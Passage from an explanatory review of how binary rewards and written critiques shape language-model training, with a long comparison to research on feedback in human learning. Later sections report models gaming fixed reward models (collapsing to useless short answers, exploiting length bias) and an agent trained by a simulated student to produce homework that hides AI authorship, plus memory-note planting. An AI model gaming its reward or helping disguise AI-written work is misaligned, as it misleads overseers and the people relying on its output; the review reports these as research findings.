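The weight α grows with the disagreement between the student and the self-teacher, on the assumption that strong disagreement means the solution has distorted the self-teacher's probabilities. If the student gives `+ 1` a probability of 0.9, the self-teacher gives it 0.05 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.41. On science questions, DemoPSD beat both SDPO and GRPO. Its performance also held steady on GPQA, a separate set of difficult science questions, while SDPO's gradually declined. But in the `range` example the self-teacher is right, and DemoPSD weakens its correction. This happens because strong disagreement can come from either leakage or a real mistake, and DemoPSD treats both the same way.

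Developers can also choose more carefully what to show the teacher. Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe if the student could work it out from what it will see once it is in use. They take the idea from robotics, where a driving program that knows the exact position of every car can train one that has only a camera, because the camera shows the cars too. By this standard, an error message about the student's own program is safer than a worked solution.

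The standard doesn't yet predict results reliably. Robert and Qader rank the bare final answer as the riskiest information, but Kaur and colleagues found it less harmful than a full solution. In a comparison that Robert and Qader cite, with a stronger model as the teacher, the final answer did lower the student's score, from 63.0% with no extra information to 59.5%. Hints about each step, without the calculations, raised it from 63.0% to 71.3%.

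### Fewer ways to solve a problem

A model can get more answers right while losing some of its ways of finding them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compares GRPO with a version of SDPO in which the self-teacher sees up to three of the model's own correct attempts. The paper measures pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, on four sets of science questions.

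| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo3-7B, self-distillation | 68.7% | 75.3% |

Self-distillation was better on a single attempt, but 15 more attempts added only 5 to 7 points, compared with 12 to 22 for GRPO. Part of GRPO's larger gain may be luck, because the questions were multiple-choice and a model that guesses differently each time will pick the right option at least once in 16 attempts on most of them.

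A second experiment avoids this problem. Qwen3-1.7B had to find a path to a target through a network with several possible routes, some shorter than others. When the researchers blocked some of the routes in one test, the self-distilled model failed almost completely because it had learned only the easy routes. Showing the self-teacher a more varied set of solutions didn't fix this.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues explain the narrowing by working out what each method would converge to if the model stayed close to its original probabilities. Reinforcement learning multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two right answers keep their original ratio. Self-distillation multiplies it by a factor that grows with

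average of log( π(answer | problem, solution shown) / π(answer | problem) )

which is larger for answers that resemble the solutions shown. Suppose a model uses one correct method four times as often as another. The self-teacher then sees the common method in 80% of cases. If seeing a method doubles its probability and doesn't affect the other, the ratio rises from 4:1 to about 6:1. If the new model then becomes the teacher, the next round brings it to about 10:1.

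Binary rewards narrow the range of solutions too, despite the theory. On the networks, GRPO also used few kinds of route until the researchers added a reward for variety. Yang and colleagues saw GRPO's entropy, the spread of its token probabilities, fall rapidly during training. This happens because GRPO can reward only the answers the model samples. Each time it makes one right answer more likely, other right answers lose probability, and the model samples them even less often. Robert and Qader cite a formula that other researchers fitted to such runs, R = −a × e^H + b, where R is performance and H is entropy. Under this formula, performance improves only as entropy falls, and it stops improving when entropy reaches zero.

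Some of the narrowing under self-distillation depends on the settings. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), entropy collapsed with reverse KL or when the self-teacher changed as fast as the student, while other settings prevented the collapse. But entropy is an imperfect guide. On the science questions, self-distilled models had higher entropy than GRPO-trained models but solved fewer problems within 16 attempts. Nicolicioiu and colleagues didn't test error messages, and they suggest that feedback written about a particular attempt might behave quite differently.

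### Other kinds of task

Wang and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on mathematics and on programming, then tested each copy on everything. The SDPO figures are for a version with a fixed self-teacher.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, mathematics | SDPO, mathematics | GRPO, programming | SDPO, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 32.7% | 44.7% | 56.4% | 33.5% | 49.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 46.7% | 52.9% | 48.5% | 46.8% | 60.1% |
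| Logic puzzles | 81.6% | 80.8% | 74.5% | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| GPQA | 62.9% | 62.8% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 60.3% |

SDPO changed the scores far more than GRPO did, both up and down. Training on programming with SDPO raised the AIME score by 17 points, which is hard to explain by what the model learned about programming. The model was probably making better use of mathematical ability it already had. But SDPO also lowered the GPQA score whichever subject the model trained on, and training on mathematics lowered the logic puzzle score by seven points.

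Wang and colleagues found the largest losses on tasks moderately similar to the training problems. They suggest that these tasks are similar enough for training to affect them but too different to benefit. This explanation fits their results, but a developer would struggle to predict which tasks are at risk.

### Keeping old skills

After training Qwen3-8B on programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues tested it on following instructions, answering users' requests, creative writing and general knowledge. Its average score was 43.5 before training, 42.4 after SDPO, 41.8 after GRPO, and 41.4 after fine-tuning on the self-teacher's correct answers. SDPO improved programming more than GRPO did and lowered the average on these other tasks less, although the 0.6-point difference is small.

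The result was very different when Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, then science, then tool use, then programming. SDPO was well ahead of GRPO after the first two stages. By the end, the SDPO model's mathematics score had fallen from 56.4% to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. With a self-teacher that followed the student more quickly, the model's scores fell close to zero in the third stage. The GRPO model learned less at each stage but finished above its starting point in every subject.

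Robert and Qader suggest that forgetting depends on how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. They cite a study in which the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. SDPO applies a training signal to every token and, in Wang and colleagues' measurements, changed the model's weights and answers more than GRPO did. After training on one subject, the forgetting may be too small to notice, as in Hübotter and colleagues' test, but it can build up over several subjects. A developer training in stages would need to retest the old skills after each stage, because a good result after the first is little evidence that the skills will survive the fourth.

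## Do people learn more from explanations than from marks?

Teachers also choose between marking an answer and explaining it. Psychologists have studied the effects of feedback since the early 1900s, and they usually distinguish three kinds. The table shows an example of each, based on *Supporting comprehension* (2025), an experiment in which students read a text and then took a practice test. One question was "What causes violent eruptions?" Suppose a student picks fluid magmas that are low in silica, when the right answer is magmas from melted continental plates.

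| Kind of feedback | What the student reads | Nearest signal in training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of results | "Incorrect." | Binary reward |
| Knowledge of the correct response | "Incorrect. The answer is magmas from melted continental plates." | The final answer |
| Elaborated feedback | The same, plus "These magmas are thick and trap gas, so pressure builds up." | A reference solution or a critique |

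The explanation in the last row is invented, whereas the researchers copied theirs from the text the students had read. Both explain why the right answer is right, whichever wrong answer the student chose, so they are closer to a reference solution than to a critique. The term "elaborated feedback" covers both reference solutions and critiques. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2007), a review of more than 100 publications, lists six forms of it, from teaching the topic again to diagnosing the misconception behind a particular mistake.

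### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Those experiments use different tests, so researchers convert each result into an effect size, usually written d:

d = (average score with feedback − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

*A study of the effect of question feedback types on learning engagement* (2025) tested three groups of about 30 people on a panoramic video about the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping. The average score was 8.77 without feedback, 10.03 with simple feedback and 11.23 with elaborated feedback. The standard deviation was about 2, so the effect size was roughly 0.6 for simple feedback and 1.2 for elaborated feedback.

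*Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students’ learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij et al., 2015) compared the three kinds of feedback most directly, using 70 effect sizes calculated from 40 studies of computer-based lessons. The last column of the table gives each average as a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Feedback | Effect size | Share of the comparison group that the average student outscores |
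|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.05 | 52% |
| Correct answer | 0.32 | 63% |
| Explanation | 0.49 | 69% |

Marks alone had almost no effect on learning. Explanations helped most, and their advantage was largest for higher-order learning, such as applying an idea to a new case. Individual results ranged widely, from −0.78 to 2.29.

Much of the benefit of an explanation may come from the correct answer, which explanations usually include. In these averages, the answer alone accounts for 0.27 of the 0.44 difference between a mark and an explanation. This estimate is rough because different studies contributed to each average, but Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) also conclude from earlier meta-analyses that feedback works largely because it contains the correct response.

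Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined far more research: 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, or 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values. One study of music as a reward, with 20 people in each group, had supplied an effect of 11.98. They also sorted some of the effects by type of feedback:

| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Effect size |
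|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 |

The last row doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the categories don't match the usual three. Corrective feedback here includes both marks and correct answers, and sometimes advice on how to do better. To count as high-information, feedback also had to help learners manage their own attention, emotions or motivation. The figure of 0.99 therefore measures a broader kind of teaching than explanations alone, and it comes from only 42 effects.

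Even the overall average is probably too high. Effects averaged 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations, which suggests that weak results were harder to publish. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42, while those that only compared scores before and after feedback averaged 0.63. Students can improve between two tests for reasons other than feedback, so 0.42 is the more reliable figure. Hattie's earlier estimate, which counted some studies more than once, was 0.79.

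### Experiments where the explanation added little

Some experiments found no advantage for explanations. In *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning*, Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned students at a Dutch college to three groups. One group got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, another got the same feedback later, and the third was only told which answers were right, also later. The kind of feedback had no significant effect on the students' results.

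Diagnosing a student's particular mistake may also be unnecessary. Shute describes three studies by Sleeman and colleagues (1989) in which human tutors taught algebra. Some tutors addressed each student's specific errors, while others showed the correct procedure again. Both approaches worked better than no tutoring, but neither worked better than the other. Of two earlier studies on the same question, one favoured pointing out the errors and the other found no difference. Research on people therefore offers no firm parallel to the small advantage that Kara and Ersoy found for critiques that followed a model's own steps.

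The evidence is also mixed on whether lessons carry over to new tasks. Phye and Sanders (1994), whom Shute cites, gave students practising verbal analogies either general advice or the correct answers. The students who saw the answers remembered more but did no better on new problems. However, *The Impact of Emotional Feedback and Elaborated Feedback of a Pedagogical Agent* (2022) cites an experiment by Moreno in which students learning about plants remembered and applied the material better with explanations than with marks.

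### When feedback makes people do worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effects based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but it lowered performance in more than a third of cases. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative explains why performance fell so often. Wisniewski and colleagues, who included only educational studies, found that 17% of effects were negative.

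Kluger and DeNisi argue that feedback helps most when it directs people's attention to the details of the task, and less when it makes them think about themselves. In their data, praise and threats to self-esteem made feedback less effective, while giving people the correct answer or telling them how much they had improved made it more effective.

This could explain a result that Shute takes from a summary by the education researcher Dylan Wiliam. Students who received only comments learned a lot, while those who received grades, with or without comments, learned nothing. The students who received both probably looked at the grade and ignored the comments. Shute advises teachers to be cautious with overall grades and to avoid comparing students with one another, because comparisons can lead weaker students to blame a lack of ability and expect to fail again.

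Rewards can also reduce the desire to learn. About a fifth of the motivation effects that Wisniewski and colleagues collected were negative, and 86% of the feedback that produced them was rewards or punishments with no useful information.

An explanation can also come too early. Shute summarises a meta-analysis of 40 studies by Bangert-Drowns and colleagues (1991), which found that feedback helped less when students could look up the answer before responding. A student who can copy the answer doesn't need to search their memory or work through the problem. A series of hints that always ends with the answer has the same weakness, because students can skip through them without thinking.

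Feedback that arrives after every attempt may also make learners depend on it. Schmidt and colleagues (1989) had people practise a simple timed movement and gave them their results after every 1, 5, 10 or 15 tries. Those who waited longer did worse during practice but better on a later test without feedback. Frequent feedback isn't always harmful, though. Programming students who had to correct each error right away finished their exercises fastest and did as well on the final tests as students who had more control over when to get help.

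Long explanations can fail because students don't use them. Kulhavy and colleagues (1985), also cited by Shute, had college students read a 2,400-word passage and answer 16 multiple-choice questions. The simplest feedback marked each answer right or wrong and gave the correct one. The longest also explained why the student's choice was wrong and showed where in the passage to find the answer. The extra material did little to help students correct their mistakes, and they learned more from the simplest version for the time they spent reading it.

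The best amount of explanation also depends on the student. In a study by Hanna (1976), the strongest students scored highest when they were told only whether they were right, while the weakest scored highest with elaborated feedback. The two kinds of feedback worked about equally well for students in the middle.

Words may also be a poor way to correct a physical movement. *Feedback for Promoting Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* (2022) combines 15 studies with 853 participants and gives an average effect of 0.47. The effect was 0.71 for visual feedback and 1.15 for visual and verbal feedback together. The estimate for verbal feedback alone was −0.09, but the margin of error ran from −1.01 to 0.83, so it could be either useful or harmful.

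### How far the comparison with machines goes

Marks were almost useless to students in these studies, but this is weak evidence against binary rewards, because models get far more right-or-wrong signals than students do. Kulhavy's students answered 16 questions, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero made millions of attempts, with several at each problem. A student who sees "incorrect" once has no other attempts at that question to compare it with.

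Explanations also affect people and models differently. A person can read one, understand it and remember it the next day, or ignore it. A model's weights change only through a training rule, which applies the update whether or not the feedback is interesting, flattering or long. A model that reads feedback in its prompt is more like a student reading a teacher's comment, but the effect doesn't last.

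Kluger and DeNisi's explanation has no obvious equivalent in training. GRPO grades each attempt against the others in its group, which Shute tells teachers to avoid. Adding a grade to comments also doesn't cancel the comments' effect in training. Hübotter and colleagues' smallest model did much better with the binary reward and feedback combined than with feedback alone.

That small model also differs from Hanna's weakest students, who benefited most from explanations. SDPO helped larger models more, probably because they interpret feedback better. A teacher can adjust an explanation to what a weak student understands.

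Some failures look alike in people and models but probably have different causes. Long explanations can tire or distract a human student. In Zhang, Chow and colleagues' experiment, the self-teacher processed nearly 5,000 tokens of reasoning without either problem, yet the student model gained no more from them than from the final answer alone. A human student who sees the answer too early may stop thinking, but a self-distilled model can learn to check its work less without ever seeing the answer.

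The effect sizes don't carry over to AI systems either. An effect of 0.49 is measured relative to the spread in students' scores, so it can't be compared with one model's gain of several percentage points on a benchmark.

Research on people is more useful as a guide to designing experiments. To learn what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare it with the correct answer as well as with a mark. Song and colleagues compared critiques only with verdicts, which makes it easier to find a benefit. In the CriticOPD experiment, a model given only the correct answer scored slightly below one trained by ordinary distillation. People usually benefit from seeing the answer, and students in computer-based lessons gained 0.32 from it.

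## Why are good explanations hard to produce?

Explanations take more work to produce than right-or-wrong marks because their source has to find the actual mistake in each attempt and describe it in a way the learner can use. That source can be a software tool, an expert, another AI model or a user. By contrast, a simple rule marked each of the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made during training.

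### Compilers and tests

Rich feedback is usually easiest to get from software, since a test run already returns error messages. But this works only for tasks with something to run, and Tayal and colleagues point out that the tools need their own infrastructure and add delays.

Some tests are expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to propose better training recipes for small language models. A real test of one proposal requires training a small model from scratch, which takes about 45 hours on a B200 processor for a model with 486 million weights. Reinforcement learning would need about 25,600 such tests. Lin and colleagues estimate the cost at more than $16 million.

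Tests also miss mistakes, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) adds that models now write many of the tests themselves. The paper derives a rule for how many errors a right-or-wrong check can make before training fails. If the check accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, then

J = 1 − a − b

While J is above 0, the errors mainly slow learning down. A test suite that passes 30% of wrong programs and fails 10% of right ones has J = 0.6, so a model trained with it should still improve. When the researchers deliberately added errors to programming checks, learning broke down at J = 0, as the rule predicted.

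Experiments with wrong answer keys have produced more mixed results. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Corrupting up to 30% of the answers did little harm in most settings. Qwen models tolerated 70% in mathematics and science, while Llama models got worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found more damage. With noisy answers, AIME accuracy began to collapse after 400 steps, and improved versions of GRPO did no better than the original.

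### Expert annotators

Experts can comment on work that no program can test, such as an essay or a treatment plan, but they are slow. If a person took ten minutes to read an attempt and write a critique, 5.3 million attempts would take about 880,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. Developers therefore tend to collect a limited number of human comments and use them to train or test an AI critic. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), for example, a language model extracts the points from a human critique and an AI critique, and software measures how well the two sets match.

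This comparison assumes that the experts found everything worth mentioning. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for unstated limitations in scientific papers. The researchers read 100 of its criticisms that matched nothing on the experts' lists. Forty were correct but more specific than what the experts had written, 27 were plausible, and only 13 were clearly wrong. The comparison can therefore make an AI critic look much less accurate than it is.

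### How often AI critics are wrong

AI critics can comment on almost any written work, and they are much faster than people, but they miss real mistakes and report mistakes that aren't there.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured both on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions without seeing the correct answers. If a reviewer rejected a solution, the solver read the critique and revised its work once.

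| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 52% | 668 |
| The solver itself | 85% | 35% | 58% | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% | 3,511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 0% | 52% | 1,353 |

The solver caught the most mistakes when it reviewed its own answers, but it also rejected about a third of its correct ones, and its six-point gain could be due to chance. The reviewer gpt-oss-20b missed nearly half of the mistakes but still helped most, because 27 of its 28 objections were to wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B could solve almost none of the problems, and its reviews doubled the number of tokens without changing any answers. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may explain some of the missed mistakes.

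Critics can miss far more in specialised fields. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), language models checked engineering requirements, which state what a product must do, and missed about 90% of the correctness problems.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models gave for rejecting correct programs. They include nonexistent crashes and off-by-one errors, and complaints about speed when the task had no speed requirement. A critic that reports a nonexistent off-by-one error might lead a model to change the correct `range(1, n)` back to `range(1, n + 1)`.

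Adding critics doesn't necessarily help, since models with the same biases tend to agree with one another. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, all agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. The paper also reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for finding flaws after AI-written reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

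Invented mistakes become a bigger problem as the learner improves. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), based on AI judges at the education company MagicSchool, reports that even a 1% rate of false alarms can outnumber the real failures once those are rare. Suppose a learner gets 990 of 1,000 answers right, and a critic catches 80% of wrong answers but finds fault with 5% of right ones. The critic will write 8 justified critiques and about 50 false ones. A reliable right-or-wrong check prevents most of this, because the critic then comments only on attempts that failed.

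### What a critic needs to know

A critic can analyse an answer carefully and still comment on the wrong things. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. One set of 30 tasks tests specialised knowledge, and an answer passes only if it meets every requirement in a rubric. The researchers measured how many of the first attempt's failed requirements the best later attempt met, combining results from five models.

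| Before the next attempt, the model sees | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it starts afresh | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the verdict that they failed | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques written without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques written with the rubric | 73.8% |

Critiques written without the rubric helped no more than starting again. In one task, the model plays a strength-training coach for women, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The model should refuse, and the rubric also requires it to explicitly state the user's gender as the reason. A critic that hasn't seen the rubric has no reason to object to a polite refusal that mentions only the team. Some of the doubling in repairs therefore comes from telling the model what the rubric requires rather than explaining a mistake in its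 reasoning.

In programming, a strong model could often find the fault on its own. When told only that its code had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more problems within five attempts than it did in five independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the same verdict changed the result by at most 3.3 points. On the specialised knowledge tasks, where a model can't use reasoning to discover a requirement that nobody has stated, the verdict added only about one point on average across six models.

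Models also often fail to act on good feedback. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 842 revisions, and it judged that 22% addressed none of the feedback, 34% some and 44% all. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its attempts at revision. Other revisions fixed every problem the feedback raised but broke a requirement that the previous answer had met.

### Following a false critique

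When Tanveer's solver reviewed its own work, it rejected 18 correct answers. It kept 15 of them anyway and changed the other three to wrong ones. Self-review did little damage only because the solver usually kept its original answer. Self-distillation has a similar safeguard, since a critique that barely changes the self-teacher's probabilities produces only a small update. But if a false critique changes those probabilities substantially, the error enters the weights and can affect later answers.

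*MulFeRL* (2026) tested the effect of false critiques. In the paper's training method, a model retries a problem with critiques from GPT-4o whenever all of its attempts fail. After training, the researchers gave the model one round of feedback on its answers and corrupted some of that feedback. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on eight mathematics and science tests.

| Feedback before revising | Trained with GRPO | Trained with Critique-GRPO | Trained with MulFeRL |
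|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 61.2% | 63.7% | 68.4% |
| Accurate critique | 64.8% | 67.1% | 72.1% |
| Verdict only | 62.7% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Critique with a false diagnosis | Not tested | Not tested | 67.0% |
| Critique based on the wrong verdict | 58.7% | 60.9% | 66.2% |

Accurate critiques added about 3.5 points, and critiques based on the wrong verdict removed about 2.5. If each kind's effect is proportional to its share of the critiques, critiques do more harm than good when fewer than about 40% of them are accurate.

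The corrupted critiques appeared only after training, but the researchers also varied the critic used during training. GRPO, which needs no critic, reached 61.2%.

| Critic during training | SDPO | RLTF-FM | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| A frozen copy of the learner | 60.1% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
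| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 62.8% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

With the weakest critic, three of the four methods ended about three points below GRPO, and MulFeRL only matched it. Every model still did much better than the 50.3% it scored before training, but the developers would have done better without the weak critiques.

A critic doesn't always have to be stronger than the learner. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), a model trained on its own critiques of its attempts achieved most of the gain over GRPO that it achieved with critiques from GPT-5.2. In the same paper, quoting the faulty step mainly helps the self-teacher locate the mistake, while explaining why the step is wrong helps it correct the mistake. A critic can quote the right step but give the wrong reason.

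Other researchers write bad critiques on purpose to train better critics. *GoodPoint* (2026) takes reviewers' comments on scientific papers and makes vague, generic or inaccurate versions, so that a model can learn the difference. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) similarly alters critiques of video captions, for example by changing the stated colour of a man's clothes.

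### Feedback that gives away the answer

The Seq@K results suggest showing the critic the rubric or the correct answer, but the critic may then pass the answer on to the model. *LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the extreme case by putting the correct answer in the model's prompt during reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the training problems rose quickly, but accuracy on new problems was no better than with GRPO. The model had learned to use the answer it was given instead of solving the problem.

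Showing the model correct solutions to other problems also did no better than GRPO, because these solutions contained nothing to copy and the model often ignored them and answered directly.

LANPO changes both kinds of feedback. In the first, the model critiques its earlier attempt at a problem step by step, without being told whether the attempt was right, then writes a new solution. In the second, the software picks solutions to similar problems and the model condenses them into general principles and common pitfalls. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests taken without feedback.

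| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.8% | 62.3% |
| Critiques of its own attempts | 44.3% | 64.0% |
| Principles from similar problems | 44.7% | 64.9% |
| Both | 44.1% | 62.9% |

The gains are small, and combining the two kinds of feedback worked less well than using the better one alone. When the answer is hidden, the critic may also once again fail to recognise a mistake.

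A compromise is to show the critic the answer with instructions not to reveal it, but the critic may still give too much away. Even with the answer, the critic may be unable to explain a mistake. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026), the critic sees only the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, so it has to work out where the reasoning went wrong.

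### Critics that become less reliable during training

Developers usually test a critic or reward model on answers the learner gives before training, but training changes those answers. Lin and colleagues measured how this change affects a fixed reward model. To avoid running a real experiment for every proposed training recipe, they had GPT-6 Sol predict how well each recipe would work, based on the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. They used these predictions to reward the learner.

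At several points in training, they ran the learner's proposals for real and compared each one with the others in its group. The table shows how often the predicted and real advantages had the same sign, which would happen about half the time by chance. It also shows how many of the proposals that training made more likely were actually worse than their group's average.

| Training step | Fixed model: same sign | Fixed model: wrongly rewarded | Updated model: same sign |
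|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 18% | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 46% | 0.65 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 55% | 0.62 |

The fixed model's predictions got worse because training favours whatever the model overrates. The fixed model predicted a reward of about +0.7 to +1.25 for one change to NanoChat, a small open-source language model, but the actual reward was about −1.46. By step 64, that change appeared in 79% of the learner's proposals for NanoChat, up from about 30%.

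For the updated model, Lin and colleagues paused training three times in the first 96 steps to test the proposals with the highest predictions, then added the results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt. The longer run, to step 128, included a fourth round. The first three rounds required 100 extra experiments. Testing the same number of randomly chosen proposals was much less effective because it often missed the changes that training was about to favour. Collecting the real results and predictions up to step 96 cost about $40,000.

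The effect can be even larger with a simpler reward model. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a fixed reward model scored programs by their surface features. Its scores rose from 0.44 to 0.62 during training, while the real reward, measured by running the programs, rose to 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. By the end, the learner was writing useless answers of about 17 tokens. Updating the reward model with results from real runs kept the final real reward at 0.40, while updating it with an AI judge's estimates gave about 0.29.

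Not every fixed critic fails this way. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) compared training on a fixed critic's scores with training on known answers over 300 steps. The best scores on the 2026 AIME were nearly the same, at 25.7% and 25.0% respectively. But versions that used a continuous score got worse later in training, as the learner exploited the critic's length bias.

These studies used numerical scores. The learner's answers also change when a critic writes comments instead, but the studies didn't measure how this affects the accuracy of the comments.

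### A critique for every attempt

Running a large critic on every attempt is expensive. Lin and colleagues list GPT-6 Sol's price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, reading 5.3 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $106,000, and writing 5,000 tokens of reasoning and comments on each would add $265,000.

MulFeRL limits the extra work by using critiques only when every attempt at a problem fails. This happens most often early in training, so the extra work decreases as the model improves. Each training step still takes longer than in GRPO because the model also has to generate the revised attempts.

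A developer could also spend the money on the critic's own solutions. The MulFeRL paper compares this option with buying critiques, which Song and colleagues' experiments did not do. For about the same spending on GPT-4o, a model trained on GPT-4o's solutions scored 66.2%, while one trained with MulFeRL scored 68.4%. SDPO, RLTF-FM and Critique-GRPO, when given GPT-4o's critiques, all scored lower than training on solutions. Critiques can therefore be worth paying for, but the result depends heavily on the method that uses them.

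### Learning from users' replies

Users comment on answers for free, and they know what they wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models could repair faults inserted into texts. The larger of two models fixed 77% of the faults without feedback and 97% with it. Yet AI judges tended to prefer the revisions this model made without feedback, so their judgement is a poor substitute for the user's.

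Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, turn replies into training signals for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that works on a user's computer:

1. The agent answers, and the user replies.
2. A judge model reads both and votes several times on whether the answer was good, bad or neither. The majority vote becomes the reward.
3. The judge decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge rewrites the correction as a short hint.
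4. The software adds the hint to the original prompt and recomputes the probabilities of the agent's answer, as in SDPO.
5. Training combines the reward with the signal from the hint.

Feedback such as "You should have checked the file first" produces both a reward and a hint, while "Thanks, looks good" produces only a reward. The judge isn't forced to write a hint in the second case because the hint would be poor and would make training unstable.

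Even useful replies can lead to bad hints. A vague hint can make the self-teacher give high probability to tokens that the student would almost never produce, causing erratic updates. The software therefore compares several possible hints and picks the one that leaves the most overlap between the student's and self-teacher's four most probable tokens. With Qwen3-32B, the agent learned the users' preferences in 12.5 sessions with this rule, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints and 15.8 with rewards alone, so randomly chosen hints gave no benefit. However, the rule may reject a correct hint that calls for a large change.

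The main experiment used a smaller model, and another language model played the users, who were a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The agent needed an average of 10.3 sessions to learn their preferences with rewards and hints, 14.1 with rewards alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Hints alone were slow, probably because few replies contain one. When the researchers trained a separate agent for each user, rewards and hints together took 15.0 sessions, hardly better than the 15.1 for a memory tool that stores notes without changing any weights.

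Feedback from real users is likely to be much noisier than feedback from the simulated users, whose preferences could be checked by a program, such as no bold text, at least 100 tokens, or a phrase like "well done!" The system treats a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction, but a person might repeat a question because they were distracted or had changed their mind.

Privacy is another problem. The user's computer sends the conversations to a training server over a confidential connection, but the server still has to process them, and the trained weights could retain private details. If several people share a model, one person's replies also change the answers others get.

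Users can also train a model to do something harmful. The simulated student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it, and the agent learned this in about 12 sessions. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes an earlier version in which the agent's score for matching this student's preferences rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight training steps. The method rewards whatever satisfies the user, so a hostile user of a shared model could try to change its behaviour for everyone. Tayal and colleagues describe a similar risk for agents that store notes, since a planted note can affect later sessions. Removing a lesson from a model's weights is harder than deleting a note.

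### Mistakes that no available judge can explain

A model that makes a mistake because it lacks a fact can't supply that fact in its own critique. A critique from a larger model or an expert can help only if it includes the missing fact. When a problem is too hard for every available critic, they are all in the same position as Llama-3.1-8B in Tanveer's experiment, which reviewed solutions to problems it couldn't solve and contributed nothing.

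A right-or-wrong signal may still be available when a good explanation is hard to produce. Training a small language model shows whether a new training recipe works, even if no one can explain why. A program that checks mathematical proofs can reject a faulty step without indicating what idea would complete the proof.

For other tasks, even the verdict comes late or never. The results of advice on a company's strategy may take years to appear, and they depend on much besides the advice. An AI critic can still explain in detail what is wrong with the advice. But the 80 agents that agreed on the OpenSSL flaw also had detailed explanations, and only a practical test showed they were wrong. Without such a test, a developer has no reliable way to tell a correct explanation from a convincing false one.

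## What wrong lessons can each kind of signal teach?

A model can learn the wrong lesson even from a signal that contains no errors. A binary reward doesn't measure how the model reached its answer, so it also makes bad methods more likely when they lead to right answers. Rich feedback covers more of the model's work, but it contains the preferences and mistakes of whoever wrote it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

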